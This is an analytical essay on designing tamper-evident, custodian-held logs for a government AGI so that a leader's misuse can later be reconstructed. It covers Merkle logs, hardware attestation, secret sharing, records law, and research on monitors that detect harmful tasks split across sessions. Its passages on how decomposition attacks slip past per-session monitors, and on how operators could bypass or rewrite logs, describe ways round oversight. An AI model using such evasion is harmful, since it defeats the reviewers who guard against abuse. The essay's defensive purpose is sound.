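Zhang's paper describes PunkGo, a system for people who run AI agents on their own computers. Its trusted core, the kernel, checks each action an agent submits against the agent's permissions and budget, holds some actions for human approval, and adds the accepted ones to a Merkle tree. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on its type, and the system handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

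The only evidence for PunkGo also comes from its developer's own testing. In one test, Zhang altered an event directly in the database. The event's hash changed and its inclusion proof failed, as it should. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the software loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry, so this version could not handle a log of a million entries.

PunkGo does not log the actions it refuses. That may be sensible on a personal computer, but in the invented case a record of a refused request could be the best lead in the log, if an official had begun by asking outright for the pressure files.

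Zhang also excludes attacks by anyone with full administrator rights over the machine, who could stop the kernel, change the database and rebuild the tree. That is reasonable when the administrator owns the machine and the log exists for the owner's benefit. It is less reasonable for a national AGI, whose administrator would answer to the leader under review.

### False, missing and early entries

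None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software falsely records "routine briefing", the tree preserves that entry unchanged. PunkGo records what an agent claims to have done, and Zhang says that the kernel does not check the claim against the outside world.

They also don't show that every action was entered, so the meters and second records described earlier are still needed to check that. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal.

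The methods also cannot reveal tampering that happened before the first commitment. If the agency issues its first root in April, its staff could have written all of March's log the night before. The witnesses should therefore receive a root before the system handles its first request, ideally under a leader who has nothing to hide yet.

A witness who kept only the roots can show that the log has changed, but needs a surviving copy to show which entry changed or what it used to contain. Someone also has to do the checking. Crosby and Wallach insist on this because an operator who knows that nobody will audit a commitment can tamper freely with the entries under it.

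The aide in the invented case would be wise not to tamper with the log, because each of the 40 entries looks innocent and a broken proof would attract far more attention than any of them. The tamper-evident log would then preserve the entries so that someone could connect them later.

### When the leader controls the operator, the hardware and most witnesses

Suppose seven of nine witnesses do what the leader wants. In June the agency rewrites March's entries, and the seven discard their old commitments and endorse the new log. The other two still have the roots the agency signed in March, and the agency cannot produce a proof that connects those roots to June's log. Anyone can check the agency's signature, so this evidence does not depend on a vote. The rules should therefore let a single valid, conflicting commitment start an investigation, whatever the other witnesses say. The agency might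 claim that someone stole its signing key and forged the old roots, but that would be hard to believe if the roots had also appeared in a newspaper or on a public blockchain in March.

Two honest witnesses would not help if the agency had lied from the start. If it had entered a false version in March, all nine witnesses would have stored commitments to that version, and June's log would be consistent with those commitments.

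As another defence, Schneier and Kelsey suggest linking separate logs. Two machines exchange the latest values of their hash chains, and each enters the other's value in its own log. If the AGI's log did this every day with the logs of the tax authority, the land registry and the courts, anyone who wanted to rewrite the entries for March would have to rewrite those logs as well. The leader may control the tax authority, but probably does not yet control the courts, since the leader is trying to put them under pressure.

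Staff who control the hardware are a more serious problem, because they can change the logging software itself. The usual proposal is hardware attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to alter, and the chip signs a hash of the program it has loaded. An outsider compares this hash with the hash of the published program. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway between the agents and their tools in such an area. At present, an outsider has to trust that the agency sent every action through the recorder. With attestation, the outsider could check that the gateway was running the published code, which would make the gateway harder to bypass. Both their paper and Zhang's leave building this to future work.

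Attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. If someone ran an unlogged copy of the model on ordinary servers, those servers would produce no signed statement, and no one would be alerted that it was missing. The designers could try to prevent this by encrypting the model so that only attested machines could obtain the key, but they would have to do so before the leader's staff had an unencrypted copy.

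Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that even then, someone could steal an attestation key or find a way around the attested software. These risks are greater when the suspect is a head of state. The state has the chips in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack them. Crosby and Wallach point out that trusted hardware is only as good as its protection against someone with complete physical access. The state may also have legal power over the company that made the chips. If the leader could compel that company to certify a false attestation key, an altered gateway would pass the outsider's check.

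## Who holds the log, for how long, and who can read it

If tampering would be detected, the aide in the invented case may prefer to have the whole log destroyed. The witnesses could then prove that a log of a million entries had existed, but nobody could rebuild any of them from a 32-byte root. To preserve the evidence, bodies outside the agency have to hold the entries themselves. A custodian is a body that holds a copy of the log or a share of the key needed to read it.

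### Copies the leader cannot order destroyed

Suppose the country's AGI law names five custodians: the inspector general, the national archive, the highest court, the governing party's group in the legislature, and the opposition's group. The gateway that writes the log sends each of them an encrypted copy of every entry immediately. To erase the log, the leader would have to get all five to destroy their copies. If each had a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the others, there would be about a 1 in 400 chance that all five did. That figure understates the risk, because a leader who appoints both the inspector general and the head of the archive may be able to make both comply with one order.

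Shared equipment is another weakness. If all five custodians bought the same storage system, one flaw or one corrupt supplier could wipe every copy in a night. They should use different suppliers, and at least one should write to tapes that it keeps off any network. Storing copies abroad gives limited protection if the government still controls them. Estonia keeps copies of essential state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, under protections like those of an embassy. Because the Estonian government still controls those copies, they are safer from an invasion than from a government order to delete them.

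The gateway also has to confirm that the copies arrived. Waiting for receipts from three of the five custodians seems a reasonable compromise, with an alarm whenever a custodian has received nothing for an hour. The opposition could halt the state's AGI by unplugging a server if all five receipts were required, and the agency could cut the cables and carry on working if none were.

### A key that takes three of five custodians

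A spy could steal the log from any one of five readable copies, so no custodian should be able to read it alone. Secret sharing splits a key into shares so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979.

For a three-of-five scheme, Shamir's method uses a parabola. If the key is the number 7, the software picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and forms

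y = 7 + 2x + x²

The custodians receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one such curve passes through any three of these points, and its value at x = 0 is 7, so any three custodians can work out the key. Two custodians cannot, because for every possible key, one such curve passes through both of their points and has that key as its value at x = 0. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so that two custodians cannot narrow the key down.

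There are ten different trios that could open the log. How much that helps depends on how many custodians do what the leader wants:

| Custodians on the leader's side | Can the others open the log? | Can the leader's side keep it shut? | Can the leader's side read it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, any three of the other four | Only with two more | No |
| 2 | Yes, if all three agree | Only with one more | No |
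| 3 or more | No | Yes | Yes |

With five custodians and three shares needed to open the log, blocking takes three refusals, which leave only two shares. If two shares were enough to open it, blocking would take four refusals, but the leader's two allies could read the log on their own. If opening took four shares, the same two allies could keep it shut by refusing. In general, when *k* shares out of *n* open the log, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals keep it shut.

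In the invented case, the leader appointed the inspector general and heads the governing party. The archive, the court and the opposition can therefore open the log only if they all agree. But the pressure files concern the court's judges, and a judge whose debts are in one may find reasons to refuse. The court could instead give its share to a retired judge, who must release it whenever two other custodians ask in writing.

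Destroying a share has the same effect as refusing to use it, except that it can't be undone. If three custodians destroy theirs, all five copies become unreadable, so each custodian should keep a spare share in a second building. The custodians should also generate the key jointly, by a method in which no single machine ever holds all of it, because anyone who generated it alone could keep a copy. If they use a different key for each day, they can open one day's log without opening the rest of the year's.

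### Public proofs about a secret log

The public would still have to trust the custodians' account of what the log contained. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem with US court orders for electronic surveillance. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the companies that receive them from telling the customer. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Courts intend many of the seals to be temporary but often forget to lift them, and an outsider can't ask for a file without knowing it exists.

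In the design by Frankle and colleagues, the judge posts a fingerprint of each order on a public ledger that nobody can edit. The software computes the fingerprint from the order and a random number. The random number prevents outsiders from identifying the order by fingerprinting guesses, such as a standard order with a suspect's email address filled in, until one matches. When the order no longer needs to be secret, the judge publishes it with the random number, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint. The judge must also post the date on which the seal expires, so everyone can see when an order is overdue for release. The custodians of an AGI log could post an opening date for each day's entries in the same way.

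The police agency that uses the order then posts a zero-knowledge argument, a mathematical proof that convinces a checker of one statement and reveals nothing else. For example, it can show that the email address in the agency's secret request matches the one in the judge's secret order. If even that link would reveal too much, the agency can show only that its request matches some order from the past month. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by team members Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park, makes a related proposal for courts that apply secret law.

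The design can also produce national totals without any judge revealing her own numbers. Each judge splits her figure into 12 shares, one for each of 12 federal appeals courts, whose servers add up the shares. In a simulation with random data on one 16-core computer, the servers took less than 20 seconds to add the figures of 1,000 judges. Counting how many judges had exceeded a limit took up to tens of minutes for a few hundred judges, which is still acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

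These tools are poor at exposing a project split into requests that are each permissible alone. The AGI agency could prove that every request came from an authorised user and cited an authority on file, and all 40 requests would pass. Totals are a little more promising, because if each office contributed the number of its requests that named a judge, the public might see the sum rise in the weeks before a ruling. But honest officials made hundreds of similar requests, so another 40 could go unnoticed in the usual variation. Counting only the offices that exceeded some limit would work even less well, because the leader had spread the requests over five offices.

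Frankle and colleagues assume that judges follow the procedure, and they concede that technology alone cannot guarantee that a ledger matches what happened. A dishonest agency and a dishonest company could agree to post nothing. To catch this, they propose that a judge ask for the ledger entries when the agency brings the data to court as evidence. But the leader's staff would never bring a file compiled to pressure someone to court, so no judge would ask for its entries.

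### When the custodians may delete an entry

The earliest entry of a split project has to last the longest. It must survive until the project ends, then until the reviewers have found and understood it, and then until a court can try the leader:

retention = project length + review delay + remaining immunity

If a project lasts 18 months, its review is delayed by 12 months, and nobody can prosecute the leader for a further 48 months, the log needs to be kept for 18 + 12 + 48 = 78 months, or six and a half years. The 48 months represent one US presidential term, because the Justice Department has long maintained that it cannot prosecute a sitting president.

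That sum overestimates the retention needed for a single term. A leader who starts the project on the first day in office has served 30 of the 48 months by the time the review ends, so keeping the log for 48 months would be enough. The full 78 months become necessary if the leader begins another term just as the reviewers finish. No fixed period would be enough for the leader in the invented case, who is trying to abolish the term limit. It would be safer to start the retention period when the leader leaves office, and to suspend deletion of any entry that a reviewer or court has requested.

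A leader's immunity from prosecution need not delay the review. South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in July 2026 that a sitting president's immunity, which excludes insurrection and treason, does not prevent investigators from working on a case (여, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's prison sentence*). Under such a rule, the custodians could open the log during the leader's term and keep the evidence for a later trial.

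The EU's AI Act requires companies and agencies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If logs were kept only for that minimum, a reviewer who arrived a year after an 18-month project ended would find none. The first entries from the three-month pressure-file project could be deleted three months after the last request.

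Under a zero data retention contract, the AI company keeps no record of how the government uses its system. Forethought gives such contracts as an example of why AI companies are badly placed to police governments' use of AI. Governments have a good reason to want this clause, because a company's copy could leak. But it removes the only copy outside the state, and if the ministry doesn't keep its own, there is no log at all. The contract could instead require the company's gateway to encrypt each entry so that only the custodians can read it, and then discard the original.

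### How much there is to store

The hypothetical AGI's trillion tokens a day take up 4 terabytes at about four bytes of text per token, or about 9,500 terabytes over 78 months. At an assumed 30 dollars a terabyte, the disks alone would cost around 285,000 dollars for one copy and 1.4 million for five. Electricity, staff and replacement disks would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the price of 2,000 AI servers. Compression should reduce the volume considerably, since agents read the same documents repeatedly.

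Data from tools could easily take up more space than the text. At 5,000 agent actions per request, the system performs about 56 million actions a day. If one action in ten returned a one-megabyte screenshot or document, that would add 5.6 terabytes a day. If every action did, the log would grow by nearly 60 terabytes a day and reach about 140,000 terabytes over the full period.

The designers could avoid much of this by storing only the hash of each file an agent opened and leaving the file with the office that owns it. That office would have to keep the exact version the agent saw for as long as the custodians keep the log. A land registry that changes its files daily does not normally keep old versions that long, and an office under the leader's command might not want to.

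### American law on a president's records

In the United States, the Federal Records Act would probably cover the log of an agency that ran the AGI. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 would more likely cover requests from the president's office, but the executive branch now denies that this law is valid.

For about 200 years, presidents decided what to do with their own papers, until disputes with Richard Nixon led Congress to act, as KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) recounts. The resulting 1978 law gave the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the law unconstitutional and concluded that the president no longer has to comply with it. By custom, the executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research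 Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

The office argued that the law exceeds Congress's powers and strengthens the legislature at the expense of the executive's independence. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* disagrees and calls the opinion surprising because presidents had traditionally complied with the law and almost no one had questioned its validity.

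The White House counsel then issued replacement guidance to the president's staff. According to *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026), the guidance covered only email and text messages and did not mention the president's or vice president's own records. A request to an AGI is neither an email nor a text message, so a rule worded this way could leave the whole log unprotected.

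On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to obey it while the case continues. The order covers the National Security Council but not the president or the vice president, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reports that the judge saw a substantial risk to records that staff create on personal devices, records that the president or vice president creates, and records that the president discards. An instruction that the president typed into an AGI would fall into the second group, but the order would not require the president to preserve it.

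The administration appealed. According to KJZZ, it argues that keeping all these records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly to the president. At the hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer on where the president's authority over his papers would end (Foretek 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). They had apparently not ruled by early November. Even Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who considers the current law overbroad, told KJZZ that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation statute.

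Even if the challengers win, the law will still have the White House hand over most records only at the end of an administration, so the body that might want to destroy a record can hold the only copy for up to eight years. A law on AGI logs should require copies to be sent outside the White House as the system writes them.

### The Iran-Contra messages

In 1985 and 1986, Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff arranged secret arms sales to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, whom Congress had forbidden the government to arm. In late November 1986, as the affair was becoming public, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, and his aide Oliver North deleted more than 5,000 of their own messages from the White House's internal email system. Investigators did not establish that Reagan had told them to.

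The White House Communications Agency, the military unit that ran the system, had backup tapes. It would ordinarily have reused them within weeks, but staff set the November tapes aside. The Tower Commission, a board Reagan appointed to review the affair, obtained the messages and quoted many of them in its report on 26 February 1987, about three months after the deletions. Poindexter had also torn up a signed presidential order approving an arms shipment, and there was no backup of the signed original.

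Prosecutors used the recovered messages, and juries convicted North in 1989, partly for destroying documents, and Poindexter in 1990. Appeals courts later overturned both convictions because the men's immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses. The messages themselves had been sound evidence.

In January 1989, the day before Reagan left office, researchers and journalists sued to stop the White House from erasing the tapes, which began a long dispute over records law. An appeals court ruled in 1993 that paper printouts were not an adequate substitute for the electronic messages because they could omit who had received a message and when. In 1996 the same court held that the National Security Council was not an agency. Its records therefore moved from the federal records law to the presidential one, under which courts have less power to intervene. A leader who wanted weaker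 rules for an AGI could try something similar by running it from the president's office.

### The South Korean secure phones

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, but lawmakers voted it down and it ended after about six hours. Yoon and senior officials had secure phones that the Presidential Security Service could control remotely. On 6 December Hong Jang-won, then a deputy head of the intelligence service, showed parliament a photograph of his phone's call list. The same day, the security service remotely logged out the accounts of Yoon, Hong and the Seoul police chief, which erased their data.

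Park Jong-joon, the head of the security service, approved the step after his staff recommended it. Yoon had separately told him to delete other users' data, but Park in effect refused, replying that it would be "automatically deleted" (チョ, 2026, *非常戒厳後に尹大統領の携帯電話情報を削除した前警護処長に一審無罪…証拠隠滅の意図なし*). He also did not act on his deputy's request to wipe military commanders' phones (OhmyNews, *박종준 전 경호처장 무죄... '윤석열·홍장원 비화폰 삭제' 혐의*). An automated system might have carried out both the order and the request.

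Hong's photograph survived because he had taken it before the logout. The security service's own server held a fuller copy, and Korean police said in May 2025 that they had restored call records from it. That was more than five months after the deletion and more than a month after Yoon's removal from office. While Yoon was still president, the service had barricaded his residence against investigators. The recovered records may not have replaced everything that was deleted. At Park's trial, the special counsel, an independent prosecutor, said that the deletion had destroyed the only objective physical evidence, according to Money Today's *'비화폰 삭제' 박종준 전 경호처장 1심 무죄…"증거인멸 목적 아냐"* (2026).

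The trial court acquitted Park in May 2026. It accepted that his staff had been responding to a security breach caused by Hong's photograph, which had exposed a secret user ID. In October, twenty-two months after the deletion, an appeal court reversed the acquittal and sentenced him to a year in prison, according to The Korea Times' *High court overturns acquittal of ex-PSS chief over phone data deletion* (2026). The judges held that the electronic data was evidence and that Park had accepted its destruction by approving the step, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘尹 비화폰 삭제’ 박종준 전 경호처장, 2심 징역 1년…무죄 뒤집혀* (2026).

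Yoon's own case ended sooner. On 9 July 2026, 583 days after the declaration, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence on several charges, including ordering the deletion of records from encrypted phones, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* describes that charge as directing an army commander to delete the records. The sentence also covered blocking his own arrest, so it is hard to say how much of it was for the deletion order.

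In both countries the surviving copy belonged to a body that worked for the president, and investigators were lucky to get it. The Korean case also shows how easily someone can present an erasure as routine security. An administrator can close a compromised account without erasing its history, so the rules for an AGI log should permit only the closure. The custodians also need copies that they can open within days, because a five-month recovery comes too late if the votes in the invented case fall in the fourth month.

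### The log as a target and as a means of surveillance

A foreign intelligence service would badly want a record of everything a government had asked its AGI, because it would contain war plans, negotiating limits and the weaknesses officials worry about most. In one similar theft, in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to about 100 phones, including the Greek prime minister's. They used wiretapping software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges, of a kind meant for lawful police taps.

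With a three-of-five key, a thief would need one copy of the log and three shares to read it. The thief could also store an encrypted copy for decades in the hope that better computers would break the encryption. Frankle and colleagues suggest that where a leak could be catastrophic, as in national security, the secrecy should hold even against unlimited computing power. The custodians could get that protection by using Shamir's method to split the entries themselves instead of a key. Each share would be as large as the original text, so five shares would take as much space as five copies. But the log would be lost if three custodians lost their disks, whereas one full copy and the small key shares are much easier to protect.

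Public fingerprints of the log can also leak information. If the number of entries jumps at three in the morning, a foreign government may infer a crisis. Frankle and colleagues noticed a similar problem in court districts with few surveillance orders, where learning that a judge had approved one might alert a criminal gang. They suggest letting a higher court post on the judge's behalf. An AGI agency could publish fingerprints at fixed hours and add dummy entries to hide the real number.

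At home, a leader with three friendly custodians could read the whole log. It would already contain the profiles of judges that the leader wanted, along with every question a worried civil servant had asked about whether an order was lawful. Officials who fear this might stop asking, much as the Trump administration says advisers might stop speaking frankly. But the leader already commands the agency that handles all the requests, and its staff could keep a secret copy whether or not the law required a log. The custodians' copies therefore increase the risk from spies more than the risk from the leader.

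Several rules would reduce both risks. The custodians could be required to open only named entries or dates, and to record each opening in a separate log with a public fingerprint and a disclosure date. They could also be required to destroy their key shares when the retention period ends. This would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including stolen ones, but it would not affect anything that someone had already opened.

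Strict secrecy would also make the log much less useful, because a reviewer who needs three signatures to read each entry cannot look for patterns across a million entries. One compromise is to give the review body permanent access to an index of users, offices, times and subjects, and keep the full text under the three-of-five key. The reviewer could notice that the same few judges or legislators kept coming up only if the index named the people that requests were about, but then anyone who stole the index would know whom the government was studying.

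## Linking scattered requests back into one project

Even with an intact log and an index of users, offices, times and subjects, the reviewer in the invented case still has to find the project's 40 requests among a million entries. Those entries form about 500 billion pairs, and only 780 of the pairs consist of two requests from the project. She cannot compare every pair, so she needs some property that the 40 requests share and most other entries lack.

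Software could look for a project split across many requests in three ways. It could judge each session (one continuous exchange between a user and an AI system) on its own. It could search the logs for entries that seem to serve the same goal and judge them together. Or it could keep a running list of what each person or office has obtained, and flag any list that contains most of what a known kind of harm requires.

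### Judging each session alone

Reviewing each session separately takes the fewest resources, and it works as a second gate. The later check can use a stronger model and take more time, but it examines the same text as the first gate.

A reviewer of this kind still catches more than one might expect. In their August 2026 paper on a detector called Magnet, Isak and Dressman tested one on 336 scenarios, some of them attacks spread over several sessions. It caught 44.6% of the attacks, presumably because at least one session in each looked suspicious by itself. An official's request can also look suspicious by itself. If someone in the liaison office had asked for "anything embarrassing" about a committee member, a reviewer could have flagged that entry alone. But none of the 40 requests contains anything like that.

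### Searching for a shared goal

Search software commonly turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But requests that serve the same purpose can have very different meanings. If someone building a robot asked about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, an ordinary search would group each question with other people's questions on the same topic.

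That example comes from *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained a small search model to do better. From sets of questions that each served one goal, it learned to place such questions close together even when they differed in wording and topic. For each new question, the search model fetches the closest earlier ones. A general AI model then reads them together, infers the task they most likely serve, and judges whether it is harmful.

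With five earlier questions in the bundle, this method caught between 58.5% and 76.5% of the questions that served a harmful goal, depending on the AI model judging them. With only one, it caught 39% to 54%. When all five earlier questions were known to serve the same goal as the new one, the models caught 62% to 78%. Better searching would therefore have helped only a little, because the models still missed more than a fifth of these questions when given the right bundle.

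The team also hid its test questions among 50,000 real questions from chatbot users. The closest match served the same goal about 96% of the time. When the team added questions that looked similar but served other goals, the rate fell to 77%. For harmful goals in the hardest version of the test, none of the five search models did better than 62%. Similar-looking questions lowered the match rate far more than volume did, which is a problem for a government log because honest officials made hundreds of requests much like the 40.

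### Keeping an inventory

Magnet does not try to guess a user's goal. Specialists first list the components that each known kind of harm requires. After each session, an AI model reads only what the system produced, ignoring whatever the user said about the reason, and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The software then combines the marks from all of one user's sessions:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

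Here vⱼ is the row of marks for session *j*, and V is the inventory. A component counts as present if any session produced it, so harmless or repeated sessions don't change the inventory. The software flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components on any list.

For the running case, suppose the specialists decide that a pressure file on a named person has five components: the person's professional record, money, close relationships, past complaints, and a plan for approaching the person. Four out of five raise a flag. This is what the five offices obtained about one of the judges:

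| Office | What it obtained about her | Record | Money | Relationships | Complaints | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Speeches and past rulings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax policy | Property and loans, in a study of senior officials | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security vetting | Family and business associates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Communications | Old allegations in the press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
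| Liaison | Nothing; it asked only about legislators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five combined | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The software should keep one inventory for each person the requests are *about*. The judge's inventory then has four of the five marks, which is enough to raise a flag. The fifth is missing because the aide worked out the approach himself. If the software keeps one inventory per user or per office, as Magnet does with user accounts, no inventory has more than one mark and nobody is flagged. An inventory for the aide who received the results would also have four marks, but it would mix requests about judges and legislators with his ordinary work, which would probably fill it within weeks.

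Inventories of people have a similar weakness. An honest background check on a judge up for promotion would produce the same four marks. Magnet's marks also never expire, so over enough years every prominent judge would reach four. Clearing them after a fixed period would prevent that, but it would also erase the early parts of a long project.

The reviewer therefore needs to check whether a single recorded authority explains all the marks. The candidate for promotion has four marks that cite one vetting file, but the judge in the table has four that cite unrelated tasks, and all the results went to one aide who had no part in those tasks. That combination should be much rarer than four marks alone, so she should read those cases first.

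### How well the inventory performed

Isak and Dressman compared the inventory with session-by-session review and with a compressed history. A program makes the compressed history by picking the 20 messages from all of a user's sessions that most resemble descriptions of known harms, and an AI model then gives one verdict on the selection. Recall is the share of real attacks that a method catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

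| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Session by session | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Inventory | 75.0% | about 95% |

The inventory's precision can be calculated from its recall and the paper's combined score. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 168 attacks and 168 innocent histories. With a set that size, reviewing each session alone would have caught 75 attacks, the compressed history 121 and the inventory 126. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. The inventory's lead over the compressed history would be only five attacks, too few to settle which is better.

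The inventory's other advantage, which may matter more to a review body, is that its flags show which evidence they rest on. If a flag reads "four of five components", the reviewer can check each mark and the official can dispute it. A single verdict on 20 messages is harder to dispute. Adding innocent sessions to the histories made little difference to any of the methods, which is encouraging for a log that is almost entirely honest work.

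The test was narrow, though. It covered only two kinds of harm, password-stealing kits and firebombs. Each attack came from one user identity, and the attacker did not adapt to the detector. Specialists had written the list of components in advance, so the method could not recognise a harm nobody had listed. The leader's project runs through five offices, so its requests do not come from one identity. They also look more like legitimate requests, because a government needs facts about judges and legislators every week, whereas hardly any honest user needs a working copy of someone else's login page that stores passwords.

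### When monitors notice

In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford studied the timing of flags in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including 1,164 in which a user led an agent through a harmful task in small steps. For most of these, they marked the window in which stopping the agent is both justified and useful. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. The median window for these split tasks was ten messages.

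Each monitor was an AI model with a set of instructions, and it was allowed to flag at most 10% of the innocent transcripts. The team tried 14 sets of instructions on Google's Gemma 4 model, and ten could meet that limit. Those ten flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful split tasks, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 6% to 50% of them. These figures are somewhat generous because the team chose each monitor's sensitivity on the same transcripts it used for scoring. Choosing it beforehand lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

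Nearly all the mistimed flags came early. That would be a serious fault in a gate, which would keep interrupting work that was still harmless. It should matter much less to a reviewer reading a log, who can set an early flag aside until more entries arrive. A late flag is worse because it may reach her after the leader's gain has become irreversible. Early flags can still be mistakes, however. The team inspected 21 of them and found one with nothing harmful before it.

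In the monitor with the best timing, one call to the model picked out suspicious quotations from the transcript, and a second judged them without seeing the rest. A review body could do the same, since a person can check a page of quotations far faster than a full transcript.

All these monitors had an advantage over the reviewer, because each test put the whole task in one transcript and the monitor didn't have to find the pieces first. Pramod and colleagues discuss, but don't test, a case where one agent divides a task among several others. They suggest watching the agent that divides the task, since its record contains every request. In the invented case a person divided the task, so there is no such record.

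### Known officials, known outcomes

These experiments all resemble the problem an AI company faces in monitoring its users. The company may not know who a user is, whether two accounts belong to one person, or what happened after the session ended. Liao and colleagues list identities scattered across accounts and providers as one of the gaps in their method.

A government reviewer starts with much more information, because the log names each official and she can check a request against that official's duties. If a tax-policy office asks about one judge's loans, she can see that the request is odd without an AI model. The request in the table was harder to spot because it asked about senior officials as a group.

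The reviewer can also search backwards from an event. Suppose the judge withdraws from the term-limit case in May. The reviewer searches the index for every entry since January that names the judge and gets 220. She can read them in a few days, without a list of components or a theory about the project. She may notice the four offices among them, then the aide, and then search for everything else that went to him.

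Reviewers can search backwards from an event only if the event is visible. A legislator who gives in to pressure may vote the other way and say that the debate changed his mind. Judges also withdraw from cases for ordinary reasons, so a reviewer who searches backwards from every withdrawal will sometimes find a cluster of requests that had nothing to do with it. The review body could reduce that risk by listing in advance the kinds of event that trigger a search, such as a withdrawal from a case in which the leader has a personal stake, and searching after every such event, whichever side benefits.

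In other ways the leader's case is harder than anonymous misuse. The people named in the log may not know that the project exists, and almost every part of it closely resembles lawful work. The leader's staff might say that the judge had received threats and that the security service was studying her family and associates to protect her. That could be true, and a service protecting her would make very similar requests.

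An order to protect the judge should predate the first request that cites it, and the log's timestamps help the reviewer check this. If the first request dates from February and the order appears in June, after the reviewer has begun asking questions, the staff will have trouble explaining the gap. Because the log is tamper-evident, they cannot add the order's number to February's entries without being detected. The reviewer can also check whether the content of the requests fits the order, since a threat to the judge's life might explain an interest in her relatives but would hardly explain an interest in her mortgage.

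### Defining a prohibited project

The rules of the invented AGI forbid compiling compromising facts "to use as leverage". That wording describes the wrong accurately, but it depends on a purpose that only the leader knows. A reviewer could assemble all 40 entries and still not know whether the requests broke the rule.

A more useful rule would rest on facts the reviewer can observe. It might prohibit any file that covers a judge, legislator, election official or journalist, combines private information from two or more sources, and has no prior authorisation from someone outside the leader's command. The reviewer would then have to show only that such a file exists and wasn't authorised, without proving what the leader intended. Honest officials would need a signature for some harmless work, so the lists of protected people and private subjects should both be short.

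No such list will be complete. Cullen O'Keefe argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) that Congress cannot anticipate every choice involved in government AI, and that rules always leave gaps for a clever system to find. He proposes that Congress instead name "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and prohibit advanced AI in them until it has approved a specific system. The president's application would describe the system, its authorised users, its permitted and forbidden uses, and oversight arrangements.

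O'Keefe wants this mainly as a check before deployment, because AI can act so fast that he considers prior approval at least as important as later review. But a later reviewer could also compare the log with the approved application. A request from an unlisted office, or for an unlisted purpose, would be a breach whatever project it belonged to. The comparison would be worthless if Congress approved something as broad as "support for the president's office".

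Neither a list of components nor a list of permitted uses would catch the abuse in one of O'Keefe's examples. He imagines a system that searches information the government already holds lawfully, finds real crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government uses it against its opponents but not its allies. Each case would be sound by itself, but the choice of targets would be abusive, and courts rarely accept selective prosecution as a defence.

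To recognise that kind of project, the reviewer also has to count the people nobody investigated. Suppose the legislature has 200 members, of whom 40 are undecided about the leader's amendment. If requests about personal finances covered 12 of the 40 undecided members and 4 of the other 160, the rates are 30% and 2.5%. Party managers study undecided members closely, but they usually want to know about the members' opinions and districts. A twelvefold difference in requests about money would need explaining, even if all 16 requests were validly authorised.

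### Brazil's FirstMile records

Brazilian investigators have reconstructed a project of this kind from the query records of FirstMile, a state tool much simpler than an AGI. FirstMile located mobile phones by exploiting a weakness in the telephone network, and an operator only had to type in a number. It could follow up to 10,000 phones a year, record their movements and send live alerts. The Brazilian Intelligence Agency (Abin) bought it from the Israeli company Cognyte in late 2018 for 5.7 million reais, about a million dollars, without a public tender.

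Staff used FirstMile more than 30,000 times in two and a half years, according to the newspaper A Gazeta do Amapá, until the agency stopped in May 2021 after an internal inquiry. Jair Bolsonaro was president for most of that period. Alexandre Ramagem, a friend of the Bolsonaro family, headed the agency for most of Bolsonaro's term.

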